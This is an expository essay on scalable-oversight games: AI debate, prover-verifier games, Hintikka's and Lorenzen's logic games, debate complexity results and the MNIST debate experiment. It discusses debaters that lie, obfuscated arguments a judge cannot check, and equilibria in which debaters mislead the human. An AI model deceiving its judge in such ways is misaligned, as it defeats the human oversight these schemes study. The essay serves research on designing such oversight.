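# Game equilibria as definitions of correct AI answers

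## How a game can define a correct answer

Several proposals for supervising advanced AI systems take the form of games. In debate, the best known, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge decides which one wins. In a prover-verifier game, a strong but untrusted system argues for an answer, and a weaker, trusted one accepts or rejects it. Researchers developed these games chiefly as training methods, which reward a system for winning and so make the rewarded behaviour more common. But such a game can also define the correct answer as the one that wins when every player plays as well as possible. Game theorists have an exact concept of such play, called an equilibrium, so the definition is also exact once someone has specified the players, their rewards and how the judge decides.

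We need a definition of a correct answer when people cannot check the answer themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. Others are tasks a person cannot do but can easily judge on sight, such as a robot's backflip. In the hardest cases, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, and a critic's account of that flaw may itself be flawed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a software system that writes large, complex changes to a code base, which can easily produce work of this hardest kind. Suppose its answer is that a change has no bugs, and no reviewer understands the whole change. A reviewer's approval cannot define whether that answer is correct,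 because the reviewer might approve anything that looks tidy. The equilibrium of a game is one candidate for a definition that doesn't depend on the reviewer's approval.

### The reward and the target

As a training method, debate serves only as a source of rewards. Two copies of a model argue, the judge picks a winner, and the training algorithm adjusts the model accordingly. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the agents can simply state their answers without debating.

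As a definition, the same game needs no training or models. It defines the correct answer as the one that would win under best play, and that answer exists whether or not any system can find it. In Go, for example, the best opening move depends on the entire tree of possible continuations, and a single game between strong players is only evidence about that tree. A program that learns Go by playing itself may or may not learn to play the best move, but its training doesn't affect which move is best.

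*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) makes nearly the same distinction, between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether people would like the result if a model really did pursue the reward its trainers set. Inner alignment is about whether training produces a model that pursues that objective rather than some other one. The equilibrium of a debate game bears on outer alignment. A game could have an excellent equilibrium that no training run ever approaches. A game with a bad equilibrium would define correct answers poorly, but it could still be a useful training method if it improved the answers of models that stop far short of that equilibrium.

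### Players, payoffs and kinds of equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for how to play, so in a debate between Alice and Bob, Bob's strategy includes his reply to every statement Alice might make, even those she never makes. The judge is usually part of the rules rather than a player, and the judge's verdict at the end of the debate determines the payoffs. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

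Write $u_A(a,b)$ for Alice's payoff when she uses strategy $a$ and Bob uses $b$. A pair $(a^*, b^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by departing from it alone. In a zero-sum game this comes to a double inequality, for every alternative $a$ and $b$:

$$u_A(a, b^*) \le u_A(a^*, b^*) \le u_A(a^*, b)$$

The left half means that Alice cannot do better against $b^*$, and the right half means that Bob cannot make her do worse against $a^*$. The number in the middle is the value of the game, the result that each side can guarantee itself. A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all have the same value.

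Two other solution concepts recur in the literature on these schemes. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the follower will see it and respond as well as possible. Rock-paper-scissors shows how the concepts differ. It has no dominant strategy, and its Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities, which gives the game a value of zero. A leader who openly committed to one gesture would lose every time.

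The choice of concept matters because it determines how much an honest player has to know. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Bob has one honest strategy that defeats a false claim with overwhelming probability, whatever Alice does. The earlier protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has a weaker guarantee of the Stackelberg type. Bob has a winning strategy against each dishonest strategy Alice might use, but it depends on which one she uses.

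Both papers state their results as two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that if the answer is correct, an honest player can get it accepted. Soundness means that if the answer is wrong, no strategy can get it accepted, except with small probability. Both properties are conditional on whether the answer is correct. Li and colleagues represent a class of yes-or-no questions by a "language" $L$, the set of all inputs for which the right answer is yes, and $L$ is fixed before play begins.

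### A small game solved from the end

Suppose Alice defends a claim. She opens with one of two arguments, Bob raises one of two objections, and Alice gives one of two replies. The judge then rules for one of them, and there are no draws. That makes eight possible exchanges, with these verdicts:

| Alice's argument | Bob's objection | Verdict after her first reply | Verdict after her second reply | Winner if she picks the better reply |
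|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Alice | Bob | Alice |
| 1 | 2 | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| 2 | 1 | Alice | Bob | Alice |
| 2 | 2 | Bob | Alice | Alice |

Backward induction starts from the last move. Alice makes that move, so she gives a winning reply wherever one exists, and the last column records the result. Bob chooses his objection one step earlier. If Alice opened with argument 1, he picks objection 2 and wins, but if she opened with argument 2, he loses with either objection. Alice therefore opens with argument 2 and wins. Her full strategy is to open with argument 2, then answer objection 1 with the first reply and objection 2 with the second. This strategy is dominant because it wins whatever Bob does, and no outcome is better for her than a win.

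Alice wins under best play even though only three of the eight exchanges end in a verdict for her, so we can't find the game's value by counting verdicts. Bob would win if the judge had ruled the other way on either argument 2, objection 1 and the first reply, or argument 2, objection 2 and the second reply. Reversing any one of the other six verdicts would not change the winner.

The procedure works for every finite game in which the players move in turn, see all earlier moves and face no chance events. If draws are impossible, exactly one player can force a win. Textbooks call this Zermelo's theorem, after a 1913 paper on chess by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated that paper and found that most modern accounts misdescribe it. Zermelo did not use backward induction, which seems to appear first in von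 Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and he allowed games to go on forever, counting those as draws. The mathematician László Kalmár gave the clearest early statement of the theorem in 1928–29: every position is a win for one player, a win for the other, or a draw that both can secure.

Zermelo's own question is closer to the present subject than the theorem named after him. He asked whether the value of a chess position could be "at least defined" in a mathematically objective way, without appeal to psychological notions such as a perfect player. Under his definition, White has a winning position if there is a non-empty set of possible continuations that all end in a win for White within some fixed number of moves, and if, wherever Black could have moved differently, the set also contains a continuation in which Black makes that other move instead. The set therefore covers every defence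 Black has. The definition refers only to positions and rules, not to the players' skill. Zermelo noted that the value of chess's starting position was still unknown, even though his definition was exact.

### Two readings

If "yes" wins in the equilibrium of a debate game, there are two ways to understand how winning relates to being correct. On the constitutive reading, being correct just means winning in equilibrium. On the tracking reading, the correct answer is independent of the game, and the equilibrium at most reveals it. Zermelo's chess positions fit the constitutive reading, because saying that a position is won for White just means that White can force a win. Arithmetic does not fit it, because there are 78,498 primes below a million regardless of what two debaters can convince a judge to accept.

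John Rawls drew a similar distinction for justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and his terms apply here too. Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure certain to produce it. *Rawls on procedures* gives the example of dividing a cake with a good scale. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no procedure certain to meet it. Criminal trials, for example, convict some innocent people and acquit some guilty ones. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard, and any outcome is right if people followed the procedure properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of a coin toss to decide which team starts, which qualifies because neither team has a prior claim to go first.

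A debate protocol with a proof of completeness and soundness is meant to work like the scale, with a small probability of error. A protocol without such a proof is at best like the trial. The constitutive reading treats debate as a pure procedure, like the coin toss. But unlike a coin, which has no result until someone tosses it, a game has a value even if nobody plays it. The constitutive reading therefore defines correctness by a procedure that nobody has to carry out and that, in most interesting cases, nobody could.

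Whether a game can be wrong depends on which reading we choose. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) describes a game that plainly can be wrong on the tracking reading. One of two answers is true from the outset, and the debaters know which one, but the human does not. The debaters announce their answers in turn, after hearing the earlier ones. If they disagree, they present evidence over many rounds, and the human ends up with the answer that more debaters support. Evidence for the truth is slightly stronger, so the truth wins ties. The human then picks one debater at random from those who gave the chosen answer. Each debater wants to be picked, and also slightly prefers the human to be wrong.

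With two debaters, both tell the truth. If the first lied, the second could tell the truth, win the tie and take the whole prize, so the first does better to tell the truth, and the second must then agree or lose. With three debaters there are no ties, and all three give the false answer. If the first tells the truth and the second lies, the third casts the deciding vote and has an even chance of the prize either way, so the faint preference for lying decides its vote. The second foresees this and lies, and the first, foreseeing both, lies from the start. Sornwanee proves that, under these assumptions, debaters give the true answer when their number is even and the false answer when it is odd. The solution concept is subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. Backward induction finds equilibria of this kind.

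On the tracking view, the game with three debaters gives the wrong answer. The constitutive reading implies instead that the correct answer changes when a third debater joins, so the game makes no error. For questions with known answers, this probably refutes the constitutive reading. A defender can reply that nobody has to adopt this game as a definition. But then the reason for preferring two debaters to three comes from outside both games, and the obvious reason is that two debaters get the answer right.

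On the constitutive reading, the game's equilibrium defines the correct answer, so one cannot ask whether debate finds the truth, just as one cannot ask whether the winner at chess really deserved to have checkmate. Completeness and soundness are then two parts of the definition and need no proof. If correctness is defined in terms of honest play, honesty cannot mean giving correct answers, because the definition would be circular. It has to mean something like following a prescribed routine. One can still ask whether actual players reached the equilibrium, since a debate between weak debaters may end differently from best play. One can also ask why anyone should care about the answers that this game defines.

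Most of the researchers who design these schemes claim that the game's outcome tracks a truth that exists independently of the game. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they call an empirical matter. That claim would make no sense if truth were defined as whatever wins. Hubinger calls it "a very open question" whether honesty is the winning strategy in the limit of training. For Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly, and a formal language given in advance defines which answers are correct. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) likewise begins with a "true scenario", and the arguments available to each side depend on it.

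The constitutive reading is explicit in only a few places, mostly in work on human preferences, where an independent standard is harder to find. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, describe a game between two policies (ways of answering prompts) in which people's pairwise preferences between the answers determine the payoffs. On the view they set out, alignment "is defined as non-domination under the induced preference relation", rather than as the maximisation of some hidden utility. In the simplest version of the game, an aligned policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. A good policy is not quite the same thing as a correct answer, but the definition is constitutive in form.

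The tracking papers are closer to this than their theorems suggest. In the framework of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the right answer to a question is "yes" exactly when some proof passes a check. The check may use a human-judgment oracle, a mathematical stand-in for the judge that returns a fixed verdict on any simple question. Correctness in this sense depends on the judge's verdicts, though not on the debate.

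## Truth defined by winning strategies in logic

The clearest example of a game that defines truth comes from logic. In 1968 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka described a game for every sentence of first-order logic, the standard formal language of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". One player defends the sentence and the other challenges it. The sentence is true if the defender has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the challenger does. This approach became known as game-theoretical semantics.

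### The rules and a sample game

Alice starts as the defender and Bob as the challenger. They play on a fixed structure, made up of some objects and the relations that hold between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) gives the full rules, which break a sentence down step by step until only an atomic sentence remains. An atomic sentence, such as "8 is larger than 7", contains none of the logical words.

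| Sentence | What happens |
|---|---|
| A and B | The challenger picks A or B, and play continues with it |
| A or B | The defender picks A or B, and play continues with it |
| For all x, A(x) | The challenger names an object a, and play continues with A(a) |
| There is an x such that A(x) | The defender names an object a, and play continues with A(a) |
| Not A | The players swap roles, and play continues with A |
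| Atomic sentence | The defender wins if it is true, and the challenger wins if it is false |

Someone who claims "A and B" must be able to defend either half, so the challenger chooses which half they defend. Defending one half is enough for "A or B", so the defender chooses. "For all" works like a very long "and", and "there is" like a very long "or".

Take the sentence "for every number there is a larger one", played on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Bob moves first because the sentence begins with "for every". Suppose he names 41 and Alice names 42. The atomic sentence "42 is larger than 41" is true, so Alice wins. That one win doesn't make the original sentence true, because Bob might simply have played badly. The sentence is true because Alice can always add one to Bob's number. Her strategy is a function $f$ such that

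$$f(n) > n \quad \text{for every number } n,$$

and $f(n) = n + 1$ will do. Logicians call such a function a Skolem function.

Reversing the order gives "there is a number larger than every number", and Alice now has to move first. If she names 1,000 and Bob carelessly names 5, she wins that play, but the sentence is still false because Bob has a winning strategy. He can repeat Alice's number, since no number is larger than itself. Truth also depends on which numbers the players can name. If they can only use the numbers from 0 to 10, Bob can defeat the original sentence by naming 10. Negation makes the players swap roles. If Alice defends "it is not the case that for every number there is a larger one" on the full set of numbers, she must name the first number, and Bob wins by adding one to it.

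A sentence is true if a winning strategy for Alice exists, even if she has no way of finding it. In the game for "every computer program either stops at some step or runs forever", Bob names a program, and Alice has to pick the half of the "or" that is true of it. One half is always true, so she has a winning strategy and the sentence is true. But a computer that played this strategy would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can.

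### What the game adds to Tarski's definition

Logicians already had a definition of truth that doesn't use games, which Alfred Tarski proposed in the early 1930s. Under it, "for all x, A(x)" is true if A(a) is true for every object a, "A and B" is true if both halves are true, and so on for the other logical words. Wilfrid Hodges and Jouko Väänänen explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* why the game definition and Tarski's agree on every first-order sentence.

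Most of the proof is routine, but "not" and "for all" take some work. Zermelo's theorem applies to these games, so exactly one player has a winning strategy. Swapping the roles therefore reverses the sentence's truth value, as "not" should. In the case of "for all x, A(x)", suppose Alice has a winning strategy for A(a) for every object a. She can combine these into a single strategy by waiting for Bob to name an object and then playing the strategy for that object.

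This last step assumes that she can select one strategy for each of possibly infinitely many objects, which is the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. The claim that the two definitions always agree is equivalent to that axiom. Hodges and Väänänen don't think the reason is very deep. The axiom is needed only because Hintikka requires a strategy to specify exactly one move at each turn, and strategies that leave several moves open would match Tarski's definition more naturally. Hintikka kept his requirement and thought it vindicated the axiom.

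The game also covers sentences that Tarski's definition cannot handle. In the late 1950s the logician Leon Henkin considered infinitely long sentences of the form "for all $x_0$ there is a $y_0$ such that for all $x_1$ there is a $y_1$ such that ...". Tarski's method removes "for all" and "there is" one at a time, so it would never finish with such a sentence. Henkin's proposal amounts to calling the sentence true if the player who chooses the $y$'s has a winning strategy against the player who chooses the $x$'s. One could say that the game only tracks truth as Tarski defines it for the sentences where the two agree, but the constitutive reading has no rival definition for Henkin's sentences.

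*The games of logic and the games of inquiry* presents Hintikka's semantics for ordinary sentences as an answer to critics who objected that definitions like Tarski's don't explain what makes them definitions of truth. Hintikka's games connect truth with the activities of verifying and falsifying. In his account, the defender is the speaker, who looks for objects, and the challenger is a hostile Nature, which will never present the right one.

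Hodges and Väänänen find Hintikka's explanation of why truth matters unconvincing, because Nature's motives are irrelevant and nothing in the game corresponds to seeking. They suggest thinking of a winning strategy as a kind of proof instead. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the definition of truth, because which sentences are true doesn't depend on why anyone would want to win.

### When a move is hidden

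The agreement with Tarski depends on both players seeing every move. In 1989 Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu introduced independence-friendly logic, which adds a slash to mark that one choice must not depend on another. The slash is useful for stating laws, such as that a body's kinetic energy depends on its mass and speed but not on which body it is. In the game, the slash means that Alice's strategy must give the same reply whatever Bob chose at the marked point.

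Take a structure with just two objects, 0 and 1, and the sentence

$$\forall x\,(\exists y/\forall x)\; x = y,$$

or "for every x there is a y, not depending on x, that equals x". Without the slash, Alice would copy Bob's choice and always win. With it, she has only two strategies, and the winners are as follows:

| | Bob names 0 | Bob names 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice always names 0 | Alice | Bob |
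| Alice always names 1 | Bob | Alice |

Alice doesn't win everywhere in either row, so she has no winning strategy and the sentence is not true. Bob doesn't win everywhere in either column, so he has none either and the sentence is not false. Logicians call such a sentence undetermined. Zermelo's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only games in which the players see all earlier moves. Hintikka's original definitions leave the sentence neither true nor false without adding a third truth value, because no function guarantees either player a win.

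The game has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. Each names 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Alice wins half the time. With $n$ objects, her chance in equilibrium is $1/n$. The game therefore has an exact value, but the sentence is still neither true nor false, because the definition equates truth with a guaranteed win and an equilibrium can exist without one.

Hidden moves also give "not" two meanings. If "not A" means that the players swap roles, then "not A" is true only when Bob has a winning strategy for A. If A is undetermined, neither A nor "not A" is true. "A or not A" isn't true either, because Alice has to choose one half and has no winning strategy for either. To say only that A is not true, logicians add a second negation, which has no rule in the game. It means that Alice has no winning strategy in the game as a whole.

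Small differences in what a player may remember can change the result. Suppose Alice makes an extra choice $z$ after seeing $x$, and then chooses $y$ without access to $x$:

$$\forall x\,\exists z\,(\exists y/x)\; x = y$$

Although $z$ appears nowhere in the condition, the extra choice lets Alice win every time if she may consult her own earlier moves. She sets $z$ equal to $x$ and then $y$ equal to $z$, which game theorists call signalling. Under Hintikka's own convention, strategies depend only on the opponent's moves, so she cannot do this and the sentence remains undetermined. Whether the sentence is true therefore depends on the convention, a difference Hodges pointed out in 1997.

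### Lorenzen's games without facts

Hintikka's games need a structure that settles which atomic sentences are true. The German philosopher Paul Lorenzen had already proposed games without this requirement in 1958. Lorenzen (1960), in *Lógica y agón*, the Spanish translation of that proposal, traced logic to the ancient search for a defence against the sophists, whose rhetoric could make false claims seem true. On this account, logic began as a set of rules for what had been a lawless contest.

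In Lorenzen's games, a proponent asserts a thesis and an opponent attacks it. The rules for "and" and "or" resemble Hintikka's. To attack "if A then B", a player asserts A, and the other must answer with B. To attack "not A", a player asserts A, and the other can only counterattack. A player with no move left loses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022), the distinctive rule is that the proponent may assert an atomic sentence only if the opponent has already asserted it.

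Suppose the thesis is "if it is raining and cold, then it is raining". The opponent attacks by asserting that it is raining and cold. The proponent can't yet assert that it is raining, so he asks the opponent for the first half of her claim. She has to assert that it is raining, he repeats it, and she has no move left. The proponent has a winning strategy because the thesis is valid, meaning its logical form makes it true whatever the facts are.

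The proponent can therefore lose even when the thesis is true. For example, if the thesis is "it is raining, and if it is raining then it is raining", the opponent can always win by asking for the first half, which the proponent may not assert even when it is raining. In Hintikka's game, the defender of this thesis wins when it is raining. Genot and a co-author describe a game that links the two ideas. The challenger first chooses a structure in which the premises of an argument are true, and the defender must then show that the conclusion is true there. If the defender has a winning strategy, the conclusion follows from the premises.

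A small change to Lorenzen's rules changes which sentences are valid. Thomas Piecha's *Dialogical Logic*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works through "a or not a". The opponent asks which half the proponent will defend. He can't assert a before she does, so he asserts "not a", and she attacks by asserting a. If he may answer each attack only once, he has no move left and loses. If he may return to her first question, he can now answer it with a, and he wins. The stricter rules give intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to proof and rejects "a or not a" as a general principle. The looser rules give classical logic, which accepts it, though the rules for the logical words are the same in both.

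Lorenzen claimed that his games justified both intuitionistic and classical logic. Piecha objects that dialogues alone can't be a foundation for intuitionistic logic, because changing the rules produces classical logic just as well. The stricter rules that produce intuitionistic logic need a separate justification, which the logician Walter Felscher later tried to give. Hodges and Väänänen add that Lorenzen never convincingly explained what a player achieves by winning. He called the moves "attacks" even where they look more like help, as when an examiner tells a student which half of a claim to prove first. Hintikka's complaint, according to *Dialogue semantics versus game-theoretical semantics*, was that Lorenzen's games were parlour games, whereas his own were language-games of seeking and finding.

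### Atomic facts as an input

Hintikka's definition of truth looks circular, or at least incomplete. It uses the word "true" in its last rule, where the defender wins if the atomic sentence is true. The game for an atomic sentence has no moves, so its result only repeats a fact supplied beforehand.

For example, suppose a structure contains two people, each of whom may or may not like themselves and may or may not like the other. That makes four atomic facts and sixteen possible combinations. The game for "everyone likes someone" has the same rules in all sixteen. Bob names a person, then Alice names a person, and Alice wins if Bob's choice likes hers. She has a winning strategy in nine of the combinations and Bob has one in the other seven, so the truth of the sentence depends on the atomic facts as well as the rules.

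A defender of Hintikka can reply that a definition of truth for complex sentences should supply exactly this dependence. The definition isn't circular, because the last rule uses "true" only of atomic sentences, and the other rules always lead to shorter sentences until an atomic one is left. Tarski's definition stops at the same point, after reducing "for all x there is a y such that R(x, y)" to claims about whether R holds between particular objects. This achieves a lot in arithmetic. Anyone can check that 42 is larger than 41, and the game uses such checks to give an exact condition for the truth of claims about infinitely many numbers.

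The reply succeeds, but it limits the game to defining truth for complex sentences. A complex sentence is true because its defender has a winning strategy given the atomic facts, which hold independently of the game. Some recent versions of Lorenzen's games let the opponent challenge an atomic statement, and the proponent must then give grounds for it, but something still has to determine which grounds are good enough. In AI debate, a judge's verdicts take the place of the atomic facts.

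## Debate before a fixed judge

The debate game of Irving and colleagues works much like Hintikka's, except that it ends in a judge's verdict rather than an atomic fact. Two AI debaters see a question. Each chooses its own answer rather than being assigned one, and both may choose the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning.

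### One path through an argument

Suppose the question is "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, the debate could end after these two answers. Alice would have to open with the best destination, since Bob could beat any other with a better one.

In practice the judge doesn't know everything that matters. Suppose the judge is choosing between trips to Alaska and Bali, and at first prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, so Alaska now looks better. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge prefers Bali again. The judge might have felt ready to decide after any of these statements, so Irving and colleagues let the debate run until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

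If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through the debate, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Bob then wins with Bali even if Hawaii is better than both. The game still works as a definition of the correct answer, since under best play Alice would have opened with Hawaii. But the answer that wins one debate may not be the one the game defines as correct.

The debate about Alaska and Bali could go many other ways. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes one in which Alice objects that Bali is too hot, Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. Alice loses this debate too. As in Go, one path is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments only if the debaters are good at predicting which paths they would win.

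The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true for a given judge and kind of question, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They consider rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but object that "we have no a priori definition of honesty", so the two could settle on lies that fit together. With a zero-sum payoff, each debater gains by exposing the other's lies, and nobody has to define honesty in advance.

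*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is explicit that debate has a right answer to find, so it does not take the constitutive reading. Even when a person can't answer a question, the right answer "exists as a meaningful concept". It could be the answer the person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and no uncorrected biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, which despite its name is not an equilibrium of a game. It is unclear whether the idea is well defined for real people, but it is a different standard from winning a debate. It is therefore only a hypothesis that optimal play leads to true and useful answers.

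### Replacing the judge with an algorithm

To analyse the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. $H$ reads a yes-or-no question $q$ and the debaters' statements, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no.

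In a debate of two statements, Alice says $x$ and Bob replies with $y$. Alice can force a yes if she has some statement that makes $H$ output 1 whatever Bob replies. In symbols, with $\exists$ for "there is" and $\forall$ for "for all", the condition is

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y) = 1.$$

Each further statement adds another choice. Alice needs only one good option at each of her turns, but she has to be ready for every option at Bob's. In a longer debate the answer is therefore yes exactly when

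$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

If this formula is false, Bob can force a no. Denying a "there is" claim gives a "for all" claim, and the other way round, so the denial of the whole formula is

$$\forall x_0\, \exists x_1\, \forall x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 0.$$

This is the condition for Bob to have a winning reply to everything Alice might say. As Zermelo's theorem implies, exactly one of the two formulas is true, so every $H$ gives exactly one answer to every yes-or-no question. (When debaters choose from a longer list of answers, ties are possible.)

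Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, make the same point about judges who look at only part of the transcript. They add that the judge's rule completely determines which questions get a yes. Suppose each debater can say only 0 or 1. The formula for two statements then becomes

$$\big(H(q,0,0) \text{ and } H(q,0,1)\big) \text{ or } \big(H(q,1,0) \text{ and } H(q,1,1)\big).$$

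Four verdicts settle the answer, and the debaters' only role is to find it.

The proof that $H$ gives a single answer does not require $H$ to be sensible, so an exact definition is easy to get. For example, if $H$ outputs 1 whenever Alice's first statement begins with the letter T, the equilibrium answer to every question is yes, because Alice can always begin with a T.

### What a fast judge can decide

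Longer debates let the same kind of judge settle harder questions. Computer scientists sort questions into complexity classes by the resources needed to answer them, and each additional statement in the debate moves the game up a known hierarchy of these classes.

| Statements | The answer is yes when | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q) = 1$ | P |
| One | $\exists x\; H(q,x) = 1$ | NP |
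| Two | $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y) = 1$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots) = 1$ | PSPACE |

P contains the questions that a fast algorithm can answer by itself. NP contains the questions for which it can check a solution that someone else supplies, such as a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as which side wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

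One half of the argument that debate reaches exactly PSPACE is that a computer with limited memory can work out who wins any such debate. It plays through the possible debates one after another, reusing the same memory. It has to store only the current debate and the results so far at each turn, even if the number of possible debates is astronomical.

The other half turns any PSPACE question into a debate. Suppose Alice claims that a program that uses little memory but may run for $2^{100}$ steps ends by answering yes. She has to state exactly what the memory contains halfway through the run. If her overall claim is false, then her account of at least one half is false, and Bob says which. She then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 100 halvings they disagree about a single step, which $H$ can check. This method requires every step of the program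 to be deterministic. Irving and colleagues note that if the steps involve chance, Alice could choose random events that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely result.

The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate either. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have performed, Bob points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation has $m$ elementary steps, the judge reads at most $\log_2 m + 3$ bits. They conclude that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, but that is the minimum for a question that depends on the whole input. If the judge's calculation takes a trillion steps, their bound is still only about 43.

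The 2018 theorem establishes that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge $H$ for which optimal play solves that problem. This $H$ is chosen after the problem, so the one for Go knows the rules of Go. A human judge is fixed in advance, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that optimal play before that judge gives the right answers. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and they acknowledge that it models judges as limited but free of error.

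Later theory often avoids human error by assuming a human-judgment oracle, whose verdicts are correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead allows the human to make mistakes when carrying out a check, and its guarantees depend on how often this happens.

### Counting the primes below 32

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below 32. There are 11 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31), but Alice claims there are 12. In the protocol of Irving and colleagues, she must divide the range in half and say how many primes each half contains. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left.

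| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 11 | 6 in 0–15, 6 in 16–31 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 5 | 3 in 16–23, 3 in 24–31 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 24–27, 2 in 28–31 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 24–25, 1 in 26–27 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 26, 1 in 27 | 27 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 27 is prime. The judge sees that 27 is 3 times 9, and Bob wins. Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, but she couldn't have got rid of it. Her two counts have to add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one count is wrong. If she says 11 and gives the true count every time, Bob has no winning reply.

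The judge has checked five additions and tested one number. For the primes below $2^{64}$ (about 18 billion billion), the debate would take 64 halvings, and the judge would still test only one number. Bob's job is much harder, because he must know the true count in each half to see which claimed count is wrong. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, a debater can make an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that the opponent can't find. Later protocols, such as that of Li and colleagues, try to ensure that Bob can find the flaw efficiently.

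This game gives the correct answer because the judge can tell whether a number is prime. Suppose the judge is right about every other number below 32 but believes that 27 is prime. Alice would then win the debate in the table, and Bob couldn't change that by disputing other halves. If she honestly claimed 11, Bob could lead her to 27 and win. The equilibrium answer is now 12, so under best play the judge's one mistake in 32 numbers makes the total wrong every time.

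### The MNIST experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested their idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, four or six in total. They could reveal only pixels from the pen stroke and couldn't misrepresent them.

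The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. The debaters weren't trained. A search program with full access to the judge chose their pixels, trying out 10,000 continuations before each move. This was meant to approximate best play, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to debate as a definition of correct answers.

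In the main version, the liar had to declare a false digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two declared digits. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of them. In the other version, the liar declared nothing and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels | Who reveals first | Honest wins, lie declared | Honest wins, lie not declared |
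|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 83.8% | 51.0% |
| 4 | Liar | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| 6 | Honest player | 87.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 90.4% | 81.5% |

With six pixels and a liar who had to declare a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time on average. The declaration made a large difference, because a liar who hasn't made one can switch from one false digit to another as pixels are revealed. Irving and colleagues suggest that the honest player had an edge because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that do so for a lie.

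The liar won on the remaining 11.1% of images, roughly 1,100 of the 10,000 in the test set. The judge's errors on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but the successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because players couldn't reveal blank pixels. An honest player could have shown that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, if the rules had allowed it.

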